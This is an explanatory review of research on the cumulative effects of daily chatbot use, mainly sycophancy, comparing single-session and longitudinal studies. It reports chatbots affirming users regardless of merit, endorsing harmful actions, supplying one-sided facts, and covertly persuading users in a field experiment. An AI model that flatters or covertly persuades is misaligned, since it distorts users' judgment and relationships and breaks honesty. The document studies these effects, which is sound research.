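# Measuring the cumulative effects of daily chatbot use: long-running studies compared with single-session experiments

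## What a single session measures and what daily use adds

Many people now talk to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every day about work, health, money and their families. Researchers who want to know whether this habit changes people have mostly studied single conversations, on a subject the researchers chose, with a questionnaire straight afterwards. The cumulative effect, meaning the total change after repeated exposure, may be larger or smaller than the effect of one conversation.

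Enough people use chatbots daily for the difference between single-session and cumulative effects to matter. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about a quarter used chatbots daily and one in ten used them for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 8% used them about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly, while 51% did not use them at all. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports daily use among 31% of adults under 30, 34% of those aged 30 to 49 and 7% of those 65 and over.

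Other polls give lower figures. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults used AI on at least six days a week in March 2026 and 19% did by August, based on polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording. Pew asked people how often they use chatbots, while Epoch AI asked on how many days of the past week they had done so. Someone who considers herself a daily user but skips weekends would be included in the first count but not the second. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) shows that the question had changed again by the October wave, when the scale stopped at "5 or more days". Because two reputable polls a few weeks apart can differ by a factor of three on how common daily use is, a long study should record use directly rather than ask people to remember it.

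In a May 2026 survey reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, and 39% of users said they were growing overly dependent on such models for answers. This worry is worth following up, but users' answers do not settle whether the chatbot changed them, because they cannot observe how they would have turned out without it.

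### The standard experiment

Much of the concern is about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm a user's views, actions or self-image whether or not that is warranted. Suppose a man writes that he skipped his sister's birthday dinner because she had arrived an hour late to his, and asks whether that was fair. The chatbot replies that he was right to protect his boundaries and that she needed the lesson. To judge whether this reply is sycophantic, it helps to know what the chatbot would have written if he had gone to the dinner and wanted approval for that. If it would have praised him either way, he can't learn from the praise whether he acted fairly.

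*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a single-session experiment by Rathje and colleagues. Participants first rated how much they supported gun control and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to validate their beliefs, one instructed to challenge them, or one with no special instructions. After the conversation, they compared how extreme and how certain the groups' attitudes were.

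Random assignment means that chance decides who gets which chatbot. If people chose for themselves, those who prefer a flattering chatbot might end up in one group, and they might have been more certain of themselves to begin with. Random assignment makes large groups similar on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to ask about. If the groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from the chatbot.

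Researchers usually express that difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the SD, so a d of 0.2 means the averages differ by a fifth of an SD. For example, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured support for a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, on a five-point scale. Its figures imply that one SD was roughly 1.4 points, so an effect of 0.2 SD would be a little over a quarter of a point. The average would rise by about that much if one person in four moved up a point and everyone else stayed put.

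A single-session experiment isolates a cause and costs little, and other researchers can repeat it within weeks. But it measures only how a certain kind of conversation affects people who have definitely just had one.

### Hovland's explanation

Psychologists faced this problem long before chatbots. By the 1950s, laboratory experiments regularly found that a film or a speech changed people's attitudes, while surveys of voters and radio listeners found that mass communication changed hardly anyone. The Yale psychologist Carl Hovland argued in a 1959 article that both sets of results could be right, because the two methods studied different situations.

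Hovland's main point was that experiments and surveys study different audiences. *How Does Treatment Self-Selection Affect Inferences About Political Communication?* (Leeper, 2016) quotes his description of the experimental audience as "one which is fully exposed to the communication". Outside the laboratory, people choose what to listen to, and those who choose a message often agree with it already, which leaves little to change. Hovland also noted that experimenters tended to measure opinions soon after the message, on subjects where opinions were not yet firm, while survey researchers asked later, about matters people cared about and had already discussed with family and friends.

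Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) made one of the first direct comparisons of laboratory and field experiments on the same kind of media effect. Velez and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that effects are larger in persuasion experiments than in the real world. Srinivasan (2025) explains that when an experiment requires people to view a message, they can't choose whether to view it, so the estimated effect can differ from the effect of voluntary viewing.

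Leeper's own experiment shows how one can recover part of what the lottery hides. He gave some participants an argument for or against a renewable-energy law at random, and let others pick which of the two to read. About 69% of the choosers picked the argument in favour. Now compare the choosers, as a whole, with the people who had to read the argument against. Those who would pick the argument against read the same text in both groups, so on average they contribute nothing to the difference. All of it comes from the 69%, and dividing by their share gives the effect on them alone:

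effect on those who would choose the message = (average among choosers − average among those assigned the opposing message) ÷ share who chose it

If the choosers' support were 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 (an invented figure), the effect on people who wanted the favourable argument would be 0.07 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.10. This calculation assumes that a text has the same effect whether a person picked it or received it. Leeper found that the overall average hid differences between the people inclined towards each message. He also found that this inclination varied with what participants were told about the law. Among those told that it would soon affect their own bills, 88% chose the argument matching their earlier opinion, compared with 63% of those told that it probably would not. A chatbot user may likewise seek agreement about a quarrel at home and plain facts about a tax form.

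### Five things one conversation leaves out

Applied to chatbots, Hovland's argument yields a list of quantities that someone would need to know before turning a single-session result into a forecast.

The exposure rate is the share of a person's conversations in which the behaviour under study occurs. In a single-session experiment, the experimenter sets it at 100%. Velez and colleagues instructed a chatbot to argue about basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally, and expected nearly every participant to encounter the argument. It came up in about 3.4% of conversations. Sycophancy should be more frequent, since a chatbot can flatter on any subject, but it is hard to say how much more. Iyer reports that Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of test interactions with three older models. Fanous's team supplied the mathematical and medical questions and then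 disputed the answers, so the 58% figure does not show how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy.

Retention is the fraction of an effect that survives from one measurement to the next. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, one version of which was instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.168 SD, and three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, a retention of 60%. The margins of error are wide, so the true fraction could be anywhere from a small part to nearly all of it. An experiment that ends with the conversation cannot measure retention. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had to ask 12 specialists to estimate it. The specialists were told that a video had moved opinion by 16 percentage points in a survey experiment, and were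 asked what percentage of that effect would remain a day later in a real campaign. The question combines forgetting with the inattention of someone waiting for an advertisement to finish, which is reasonable for a forecast but leaves retention itself unknown.

Daily use can also lead to habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. A chatbot's tenth compliment may affect a user less than the first, or it may affect them more if they have come to trust the chatbot. Different responses can also move in opposite directions in the same people. In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' attachment to a chatbot grew while their enjoyment of it fell.

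Daily use also depends on the user's choice to return. Participants in an experiment talk to the chatbot because someone pays them to. At home, people who find a chatbot cloying can stop using it, while those who like its approval can return several times a day. The people with the most exposure are therefore those who sought it out. They might be the easiest to influence, or they might already believe everything the chatbot affirms.

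Finally, the chatbot changes as it accumulates information about the user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a chatbot that received a summary of all their earlier sessions, rewritten each night. There were no earlier sessions to summarise on the first day, so a one-day version of the study could not have measured the effect of that memory, even with more participants.

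### A simple model of accumulation

Some arithmetic shows how much these unknowns matter. The model below is an illustration, and its constants are invented.

Let b be the effect of one exposure, p the exposure rate, and r the retention from one conversation to the next. Each conversation adds p × b on average. Before the next one, the accumulated effect shrinks to a fraction r of itself. After two conversations the total is pb + pbr, after three it is pb + pbr + pbr², and the general sum is

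effect after K conversations = p × b × (1 − r^K) / (1 − r)

In this example, b is 0.05 SD, which on the basic-income scale is about one person in fifteen moving by one point. K is 60, or two months of daily conversations.

| Retention r | Exposure rate p | Single-session result | Effect after 60 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 SD | 0.10 SD |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 SD | about 0.95 SD |
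| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.05 SD | about 0.10 SD |

The single-session result is the same in every row because the experimenter forces the exposure and measures the effect before any of it fades. The long-run effect differs almost tenfold. The first and last rows reach the same total in different ways. In one, the user meets flattery daily and half of the effect fades each time, while in the other, the user meets it in one conversation out of ten and nearly all of the effect remains. Neither a single session nor a measurement at the end of two months could distinguish these two cases, though they would need different remedies.

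Researchers could, in principle, ask people again after a week. With no further conversations and one day counted as one step, an initial effect of 0.05 SD would shrink to 0.035 SD after seven days if r = 0.95, and to less than 0.001 SD if r = 0.5. But to have a four-in-five chance of detecting 0.035 SD, a plain comparison of two groups needs about 13,000 people in each, and even the original 0.05 SD requires more than 6,000 per group. Measuring everyone's attitude beforehand reduces these numbers considerably, but an effect too small for most single-session experiments to detect could still add up to a large one with daily use.

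The model leaves out most of the complexity of human behavior. For example, it holds b constant, so it doesn't include habituation. If each exposure instead had 90% of the force of the one before, with r = 0.95 and p = 1, the accumulated effect would rise to about 0.26 SD after 13 conversations and fall to 0.04 SD by the sixtieth, slightly below the initial effect of a single conversation. Researchers running a two-week study would observe the peak but could easily mistake it for the start of a longer rise.

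The formula also treats everyone alike. If half of users had r = 0.5 and half had r = 0.95, the average effect after 60 conversations would be about 0.53 SD, while a calculation from their average retention of 0.725 gives only 0.18 SD. A minority who retain a lot can therefore account for most of the total effect. The formula also leaves out users quitting, the chatbot learning, the time between conversations, and a friend telling the man to ring his sister. It sets no upper limit on attitudes, though someone already at the top of the scale cannot move higher. For these reasons, it should not be used to predict anything. It does show that p and r matter as much as b, the only one of the three that a single session measures.

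### Designs that follow people for longer

Longitudinal studies measure the same people repeatedly, with or without random assignment. Several designs do this, and choosing one means giving up something to get certain information.

A multi-session trial assigns participants at random, as a single-session experiment does, but repeats the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Researchers can watch an effect grow or fade from session to session, and can compare versions of the chatbot that diverge only over time. They still set the topic and the timetable, so they learn little about exposure rate or whether people would choose to return. Participants may also drop out during the study, which is called attrition. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a day. Attrition biases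 the results when it differs between groups in ways related to the outcome. If everyone who comes to dislike a flattering chatbot drops out in the first week, average liking among the remaining participants will rise even if none of them likes it more than before.

A field experiment randomly assigns people to different versions of a chatbot during ordinary use. Velez and colleagues built a working assistant, let 3,160 people use it for whatever they wanted, and secretly varied its instructions. This design improves ecological validity, which is how closely the chatbot, topics, incentives and setting of a study match ordinary use, but it gives researchers less control. Four in ten people in the group with the persuasive chatbot never met the argument about basic income. Dropping them from the comparison would undo the random assignment, because people who talk to a chatbot about the economy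 differ from people who ask it for recipes. So the researchers report an intent-to-treat effect, the average difference between assigned groups whether or not participants received what they were assigned. This effect estimates what happens if a company changes its chatbot in this way, and it will be small whenever exposure is rare. In this case, one open attempt at persuasion changed people's views more than eight weeks of covert persuasion did. The study still differed from ordinary life, since participants received payment for at least ten conversations a week and knew they were in a study. About 19% of them did not complete the final survey.

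In a diary study, also known as experience sampling, people answer short surveys daily or several times a day during their ordinary lives. Because they report on the past few hours, they are less likely to misremember, and the researcher can see whether someone felt lonely before or after a long evening with the chatbot. The order of events suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, since a quarrel at work might lead to both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Having to report their chatbot use every evening may also change how people use it.

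Panel studies survey the same people in several waves, months or years apart, usually without assigning them to different conditions. They can cover a whole population and last longer than any trial that has to pay people for each conversation. But Hovland's problem is at its worst in these studies. If heavy users grow lonelier over a year, the chatbot may have made them so, or people who were already becoming isolated may have turned to it. Asking about loneliness in the first wave helps, but it can't account for differences the researchers didn't measure. Panels also often rely on people's own accounts of how much they use a chatbot, and the polls above illustrate the problem with that.

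In a deactivation experiment, researchers recruit existing users, pay a randomly chosen group to stop for a time, and compare them with those who continue. The participants have already used their own chatbot for months, on their own topics, so no one has to simulate long-term use. This makes the design a natural way to study reliance, which means turning to a chatbot and acting on its output, and overreliance, which means doing so when the output is wrong or another source would serve better. But people who won't stop for the payment offered never enter the study, and they may be the ones who rely on chatbots most. Stopping also doesn't immediately reverse the effects of long use. Someone who has let a chatbot write every difficult letter for a year will not recover the skill in two weeks, so a short break can show small benefits even where long use has done real harm.

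## Single-conversation experiments on sycophancy

Most of the evidence that sycophancy changes people comes from single sessions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side and then ran three experiments on how this affects people.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers put 11,587 prompts to 11 models. About 3,000 were general requests for personal advice. Another 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. In every post the researchers chose, the verdict had gone against the writer. The remaining 6,560 were statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. For each model, the researchers calculated

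action endorsement rate = responses endorsing the user's action ÷ (responses endorsing it + responses explicitly not endorsing it)

On general advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it 48% more often (49% in the paper's summary). The gap appears to be in percentage points, because the paper labels each model with its difference from the human rate. If so, the models endorsed nearly 90% of the actions, and "49 percent more likely" in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* understates the difference. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

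The rate for harmful actions ignores responses that take no explicit position, and most responses took none. A typical model's rate rests on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so the models explicitly endorsed far fewer than half of the harmful plans they received. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that the models had to reply to the Reddit posts with a bare verdict. Random verdicts would also have cleared about half of the writers. Since the set contained no posts where voters had sided with the writer, the 51% could reflect either a bias towards users or poor agreement with Reddit.

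The models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 102 models, including those used in the leading products in September 2026. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's stated leaning than against it, and this imbalance had not changed measurably since 2024.

### Approval after a quarrel

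The three experiments by Cheng and colleagues had 2,405 US participants. In the two hypothetical experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from Reddit and read a single reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the live experiment, people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour.

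| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, approving minus disapproving | Willingness to repair, approving minus disapproving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Hypothetical, with a human or an AI as the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live conversation about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

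Participants in the hypothetical experiments also wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. In an exploratory analysis of these messages, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. Warm wording made no difference to people's judgments of the quarrel. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed that an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

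The effect on people's belief that they were right was half as large in the live conversations as in the first hypothetical experiment, and the effect on repair was a third as large. Hovland would probably have expected this, since people have usually thought about their own quarrels, and discussed them with friends, long before a researcher asks. The comparison isn't a clean test of his argument, because the live participants also had a whole conversation instead of reading one reply. They were also a selected group, since 881 of the 1,713 people recruited dropped out at screening, which required a past conflict "very similar" to one of four fairly mild examples.

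A bigger difficulty is that no group received a neutral reply or no reply at all. If the man who skipped his sister's birthday dinner rates himself 5 after an approving chatbot and 4 after a disapproving one, he could have started at 4, at 5 or somewhere between. The experiment can't show whether the approving chatbot raised his view of himself, the disapproving one lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

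### The argument that the effects compound

People in the live experiment also preferred the chatbot that approved of them. They reported 8% more trust in its competence and 9% more in its integrity, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues argue from these results that the harm could grow with use.

The argument starts from two effects measured in the experiments. A chatbot's approval makes people surer of themselves and less willing to repair a conflict, and it makes them trust the chatbot more and expect to return to it. The evidence for the first effect covers intentions and unsent messages but no actual apologies. The evidence for the second comes from ratings on a scale, and nobody counted return visits.

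The rest of the argument is inference. If people do return more often, they will receive more approval, and its effects may accumulate. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, so a preference for approval could make later models more sycophantic. The researchers think this has probably happened already and say companies have little commercial reason to resist it. They also suggest that heavy use may displace friends and relatives, who would sometimes have disagreed with the user. Surveys of people confiding in chatbots make this plausible, but the experiments did not track participants' friendships over time.

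The evidence partly supports Cheng and colleagues' argument that people take a chatbot's approval more seriously because they think of machines as objective. In the second hypothetical experiment, approval had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. But the researchers did not assign that opinion at random, so people who hold it may differ in other ways. And according to the 2025 preprint, participants praised the disapproving chatbot's objectivity about as often as the approving one's.

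A single-session experiment can't test whether this loop exists, because the loop depends on the user coming back. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested repeated exposure directly in a three-week trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*.

Single-session experiments can test whether users' preferences push chatbots toward more sycophancy, and the evidence is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a default chatbot with a more sycophantic version and asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, with a small chance that the answer would count. Participants chose the more sycophantic version 1.5 percentage points less often and found it very slightly less useful and less enjoyable. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found, by contrast, that people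 consistently chose a sycophantic chatbot over a disagreeable one. These findings are compatible, because people may dislike a chatbot that argues with them and still not want more flattery than they already get. If so, their preferences would keep sycophancy at its present level but not increase it.

### Political attitudes

Rathje and colleagues included a group that had no relevant conversation, which makes it clear which groups' views changed. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the three experiments. The first, with 1,083 Americans and GPT-4o, is the gun-control experiment outlined earlier. Besides the validating, challenging and uninstructed chatbots, it had a fourth that talked about cats and dogs. The second, with 1,019 people, used the newer GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.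 The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated supplying facts that favour the user's side from agreeing without offering any facts.

Validating conversations made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while challenging conversations had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann point out in their review of this work that the chatbot without special instructions had no effect on attitudes. Sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves more highly, relative to the average person, on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The change in attitudes came mainly from one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came from validation. If a company removed the validation but kept the one-sided facts, its chatbot would therefore be less pleasant but would entrench opinions about as much.

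*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a preregistered experiment that used a similar method but reached a different result. Its 1,968 participants talked to GPT-4 about issues including housing, immigration and economic policy. They were randomly assigned to a chatbot instructed to strengthen the view they had stated, weaken it, or talk about something non-political. The political conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, and the experiment found no evidence that they strengthened those beliefs. A second survey showed effects lasting up to 21 days.

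### Decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann looked at choices instead of opinions. They recruited 1,510 US adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. In one, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger, who would usually receive double. For each decision, participants first indicated which way they were leaning, in this example towards sending little or a substantial amount. Then they either decided alone, talked for about three minutes to a default chatbot, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

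If sycophancy entrenches people, those who leaned up and those who leaned down should end further apart after a chat. The researchers therefore calculated

change in the gap = effect of the chat on people leaning up − effect of the chat on people leaning down

The default chatbot narrowed the gap between users' views by about 0.22 SD (0.113 + 0.103), roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 SD without a chat. It did so even though it was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, with 62% of the arguments it raised favouring the user's leaning. In the more sycophantic version, that share was 77% and the gap changed by −0.03 SD, too little to distinguish from zero, so the extra sycophancy cancelled the convergence but did not push people apart.

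Participants also stated how confident they were that the right answer lay on a particular side. Again, there was no sign that the default chatbot drove the two groups apart (−0.05 SD, p = 0.18). Participants did become more confident in their final answers, and their accuracy rose by 0.12 SD on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

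Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect the slant and correct for it, as an employer used to glowing references reads a merely polite one as a warning. This would explain why people learned from a biased adviser, and why they learned less from a chatbot that was more sycophantic than they were used to. In support, they found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. But Rathje and colleagues found that people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, which would make it hard for them to correct for the slant.

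### Why the results differ

| Study | Chatbot's behaviour | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approves of the user's actions | Disapproving chatbot | Surer of being right, less willing to repair |
| Rathje and colleagues | Validates political views | Chat about pets | More extreme and more certain |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | No chat | Choices closer together |
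| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic than default | No chat | No clear change |
| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Tries to strengthen political views | Non-political chat | No evidence of strengthening |

The experiments disagree less if one compares chatbots only with other chatbots. The more sycophantic version in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment left people about 0.18 SD further apart than the default did. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Rathje and colleagues, a more agreeable chatbot likewise left people more attached to their own position than a less agreeable one did. It remains unclear whether an agreeable chatbot leaves people more convinced than they would have been without it, since only Rathje and colleagues found that it did.

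The topic of the conversation may explain much of this. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had met each problem only minutes earlier, so even a slanted adviser could tell them something useful. In the birthday dinner example, the chatbot has only the man's account and no independent information about his sister that could correct him. Many people already have a side on gun control, and a chatbot can supply them with facts for it. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer, which counts against this explanation. They still allow that results might differ for topics closer to people's identity.

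The two political experiments are harder to reconcile, because both had an off-topic control group and both measured something like certainty. They used different models, of which GPT-4 was the oldest, and covered different issues. People may have had less settled views on housing than on abortion, and explaining an unsettled view can expose gaps in it. Confidence that starts near the top of a scale also has more room to fall than to rise, though this should have affected Rathje and colleagues' results too.

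The experiment may also have missed a real strengthening effect by chance. If the 1,968 participants were split equally into three groups, a simple comparison of two groups had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.15 SD. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed and still add up with repetition, so finding no strengthening after one conversation is weak evidence about the effect of a year of conversations.

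The explanations also lead to different predictions about daily users. If people learn to correct for a chatbot's slant, long experience should make sycophancy less harmful. If they think the chatbot is unbiased, they have no reason to correct for its slant, and repeated use could add to the effect.

### One conversation and a later follow-up

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later for a follow-up survey on what they had done since the conversation.

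Of those who had discussed a problem with the chatbot, 75.6% later reported following its advice. The figure was also high in the hobby group, at 59.5%, although they had not come with a problem. Some of these people would probably have done the same without the advice, and others may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped for it. The 16-point difference is better evidence that advice on personal problems has extra influence, though career advice may be easier or harder to follow than advice about watercolours. Among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% still reported following the advice.

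The follow-up also changed the result for well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined well-being scale. A single-session study would have reported this as a small harm. Two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02, which could be chance. The initial effect was real but did not last, unlike the weakening of political confidence in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*. How much of an effect persists evidently depends on the outcome, so retention measured for mood would be a poor guide to retention for beliefs.

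Luettgau and colleagues found no link between how sycophantic a conversation was overall and whether the person followed the advice. In a later exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them or tried to win their approval. The researchers hadn't varied any of these behaviors at random, so the association may arise because people who invite flattery are also more likely to take advice.

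They also found that experienced chatbot users were somewhat more likely to follow the advice. This makes it harder to interpret Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that regular users converged more. Regular users may have learned to see through the slant, or they may give more weight to whatever a chatbot tells them, which would be worrying if the advice were bad.

In terms of the accumulation model, a follow-up lets researchers estimate retention after one exposure, but not what a second or fiftieth conversation would add. People might follow later advice with less thought if the first piece worked out, or stop asking if it failed. Luettgau and colleagues describe their study as a single brief interaction and call for research on extended use.

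### What single sessions do well

Single sessions are still the best way to find out which feature of a chatbot causes an effect. Rathje and colleagues could separate the effects of facts from those of validation because they controlled what each chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues could show that a label disclosing AI authorship gave no protection, because the people who saw different labels read identical text. Luettgau and colleagues tested eight versions of an adviser at once and found that giving it personal information raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. It would be hard to recruit enough people for so many groups in a trial lasting months.

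Single-conversation experiments also lose few participants and are cheap to run. Only 17 of Luettgau and colleagues' participants dropped out during the conversation, a far smaller share than in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues paid each participant $4 for the 20-minute live experiment, so the 832 people who passed the screening would have cost about $3,300, before platform fees and payments to those screened out. Researchers could easily afford to repeat that experiment with the control group it lacked.

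## Three weeks of advice from a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which the experiments on quarrels had not done. Their paper reports five main studies with 3,075 participants. One is a three-week trial in which people came back to the chatbot twelve times, and the other four each took a single sitting. Because the team used the same sycophantic and neutral chatbots in both formats, readers can check which effects of one conversation also appear after three weeks of conversations.

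### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 1,400 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed data from 1,364. The sample matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had four sessions a week, each 7 to 20 turns long, on a topic they picked from a list of 16.

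All three chatbots used the same November 2024 version of GPT-4o and the same instructions on tone and style. The researchers told the sycophantic version to agree with the user's views and support them. Language models tend to affirm people even without being told to, so the neutral version needed two steps. The model wrote a reply with no guidance on taking sides, and a second pass removed any validating language. For the challenging version, the researchers inserted a hidden exchange in which a user appeared to ask the model to point out flaws and contradictions.

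In the birthday dinner example, the sycophantic chatbot would tell the man he was right to stay away, and the neutral one would describe how he and his sister might each see it. The challenging one might ask why an hour's lateness justified missing the whole dinner. Participants did not know which version they had.

| When the researchers asked | What they asked about |
|---|---|
| After every session | Feeling understood by the chatbot, its helpfulness, mood, certainty, intention to act on the advice |
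| Every week | Inclination to seek personal advice from the chatbot compared with close friends and family |
| Before and after the three weeks | Feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, rating oneself above others |

The primary outcomes, which the researchers had named in advance, were the weekly question and the three before-and-after measures. Surveys during the trial also covered time spent with other people, satisfaction with those interactions, and actions taken on the chatbot's advice.

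This timetable limits what the trial can show. Measures taken only at the start and end can show that something changed but not how the change unfolded. People without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so there is no comparison group for the questions asked in between, including where people would go for advice.

About 84% of the people with a chatbot completed all twelve sessions, and 90% of those without one completed both surveys. The researchers found no significant difference in attrition between conditions and kept people with incomplete data in the analysis.

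### What single conversations suggested

Before testing any chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to rate the support they would want with a personal problem. Some answered about someone close to them and others about an AI. People wanted more understanding and care (d = 0.77) and more validation (d = 0.64) from someone close to them than from an AI. The researchers detected no difference in how much practical information people wanted.

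Another 391 people then discussed a problem of their own with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73), but about the same for information (d = 0.07). Sycophancy therefore added the kinds of support that people mostly seek from friends and family.

In the next study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, had one conversation with a chatbot, and predicted how it would go if they raised the same problem with that person. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

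If these answers predict behaviour, regular users of a sycophantic chatbot should come to feel less understood by their friends and perhaps see less of them. A single-session experiment can't test this, because the friends haven't had a chance to respond.

### Results after twelve conversations

The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two chatbots had the same effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

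| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for close others over the chatbot as advisers | 0.37 points smaller | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 | 0.20 (lower) | 0.022 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference | −0.08 | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference | 0.01 | 0.861 |
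| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Time spent with others | No detectable difference | −0.03 | 0.719 |

Of the four primary outcomes, only the preference about whom to ask for advice changed detectably. On a seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic chatbot had a smaller gap between how inclined they were to ask friends and family and how inclined they were to ask the chatbot. The sycophantic version had a real effect, but the smaller gap reflects people's views of the chatbot at least as much as their views of friends and family. Someone who has used a pleasant chatbot for a week may rate it more highly as an adviser without thinking any less of her sister.

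The lower social satisfaction is the more worrying result because it concerns life outside the chat, but the evidence for it is weaker. The researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so it wasn't part of a main hypothesis. The difference was 0.19 points, which is what you would see if about one person in five answered one point lower. The comparison also doesn't show that anyone's satisfaction fell. The neutral chatbot might have raised it by helping people see a friend's side of a disagreement, while the sycophantic one had no effect.

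The prediction from the single-session study mostly failed. People with the sycophantic chatbot reported spending as much time with others, and the researchers did not detect any drop in how understood they felt by them. Perhaps people expected a difficult conversation and then had an ordinary one. But the estimate for feeling understood is imprecise. Based on the p-value, the data are still compatible with a drop of about 0.23 SD, slightly more than the effect on satisfaction. The trial is therefore not good evidence that sycophancy lowers people's satisfaction with others without also making them feel less understood. Time spent together is also a crude measure, because two friends can meet as often as before but talk about less.

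The trial also found less evidence of an effect on self-regard than a single-session experiment had. Rathje and colleagues had reported that one sycophantic conversation about politics led people to rate themselves more highly relative to the average person. Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear sign of this after participants had twelve conversations about personal problems. They found only weak evidence that participants rated themselves more favourably relative to specific people in their lives (d = 0.11, p = 0.08). The two studies differ in subject and comparison group, so the effect may not have faded, but it did not become obvious with repeated conversations.

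### A lasting gap and a widening one

The researchers report that users' shift toward seeking advice from the chatbot "emerged early and persisted across all three weeks". A reader could easily think instead that the effect grew each week, because the paper's title says that human interaction feels less satisfying "over time" and its summary says that users "became nearly as likely" to seek advice from the chatbot as from people close to them.

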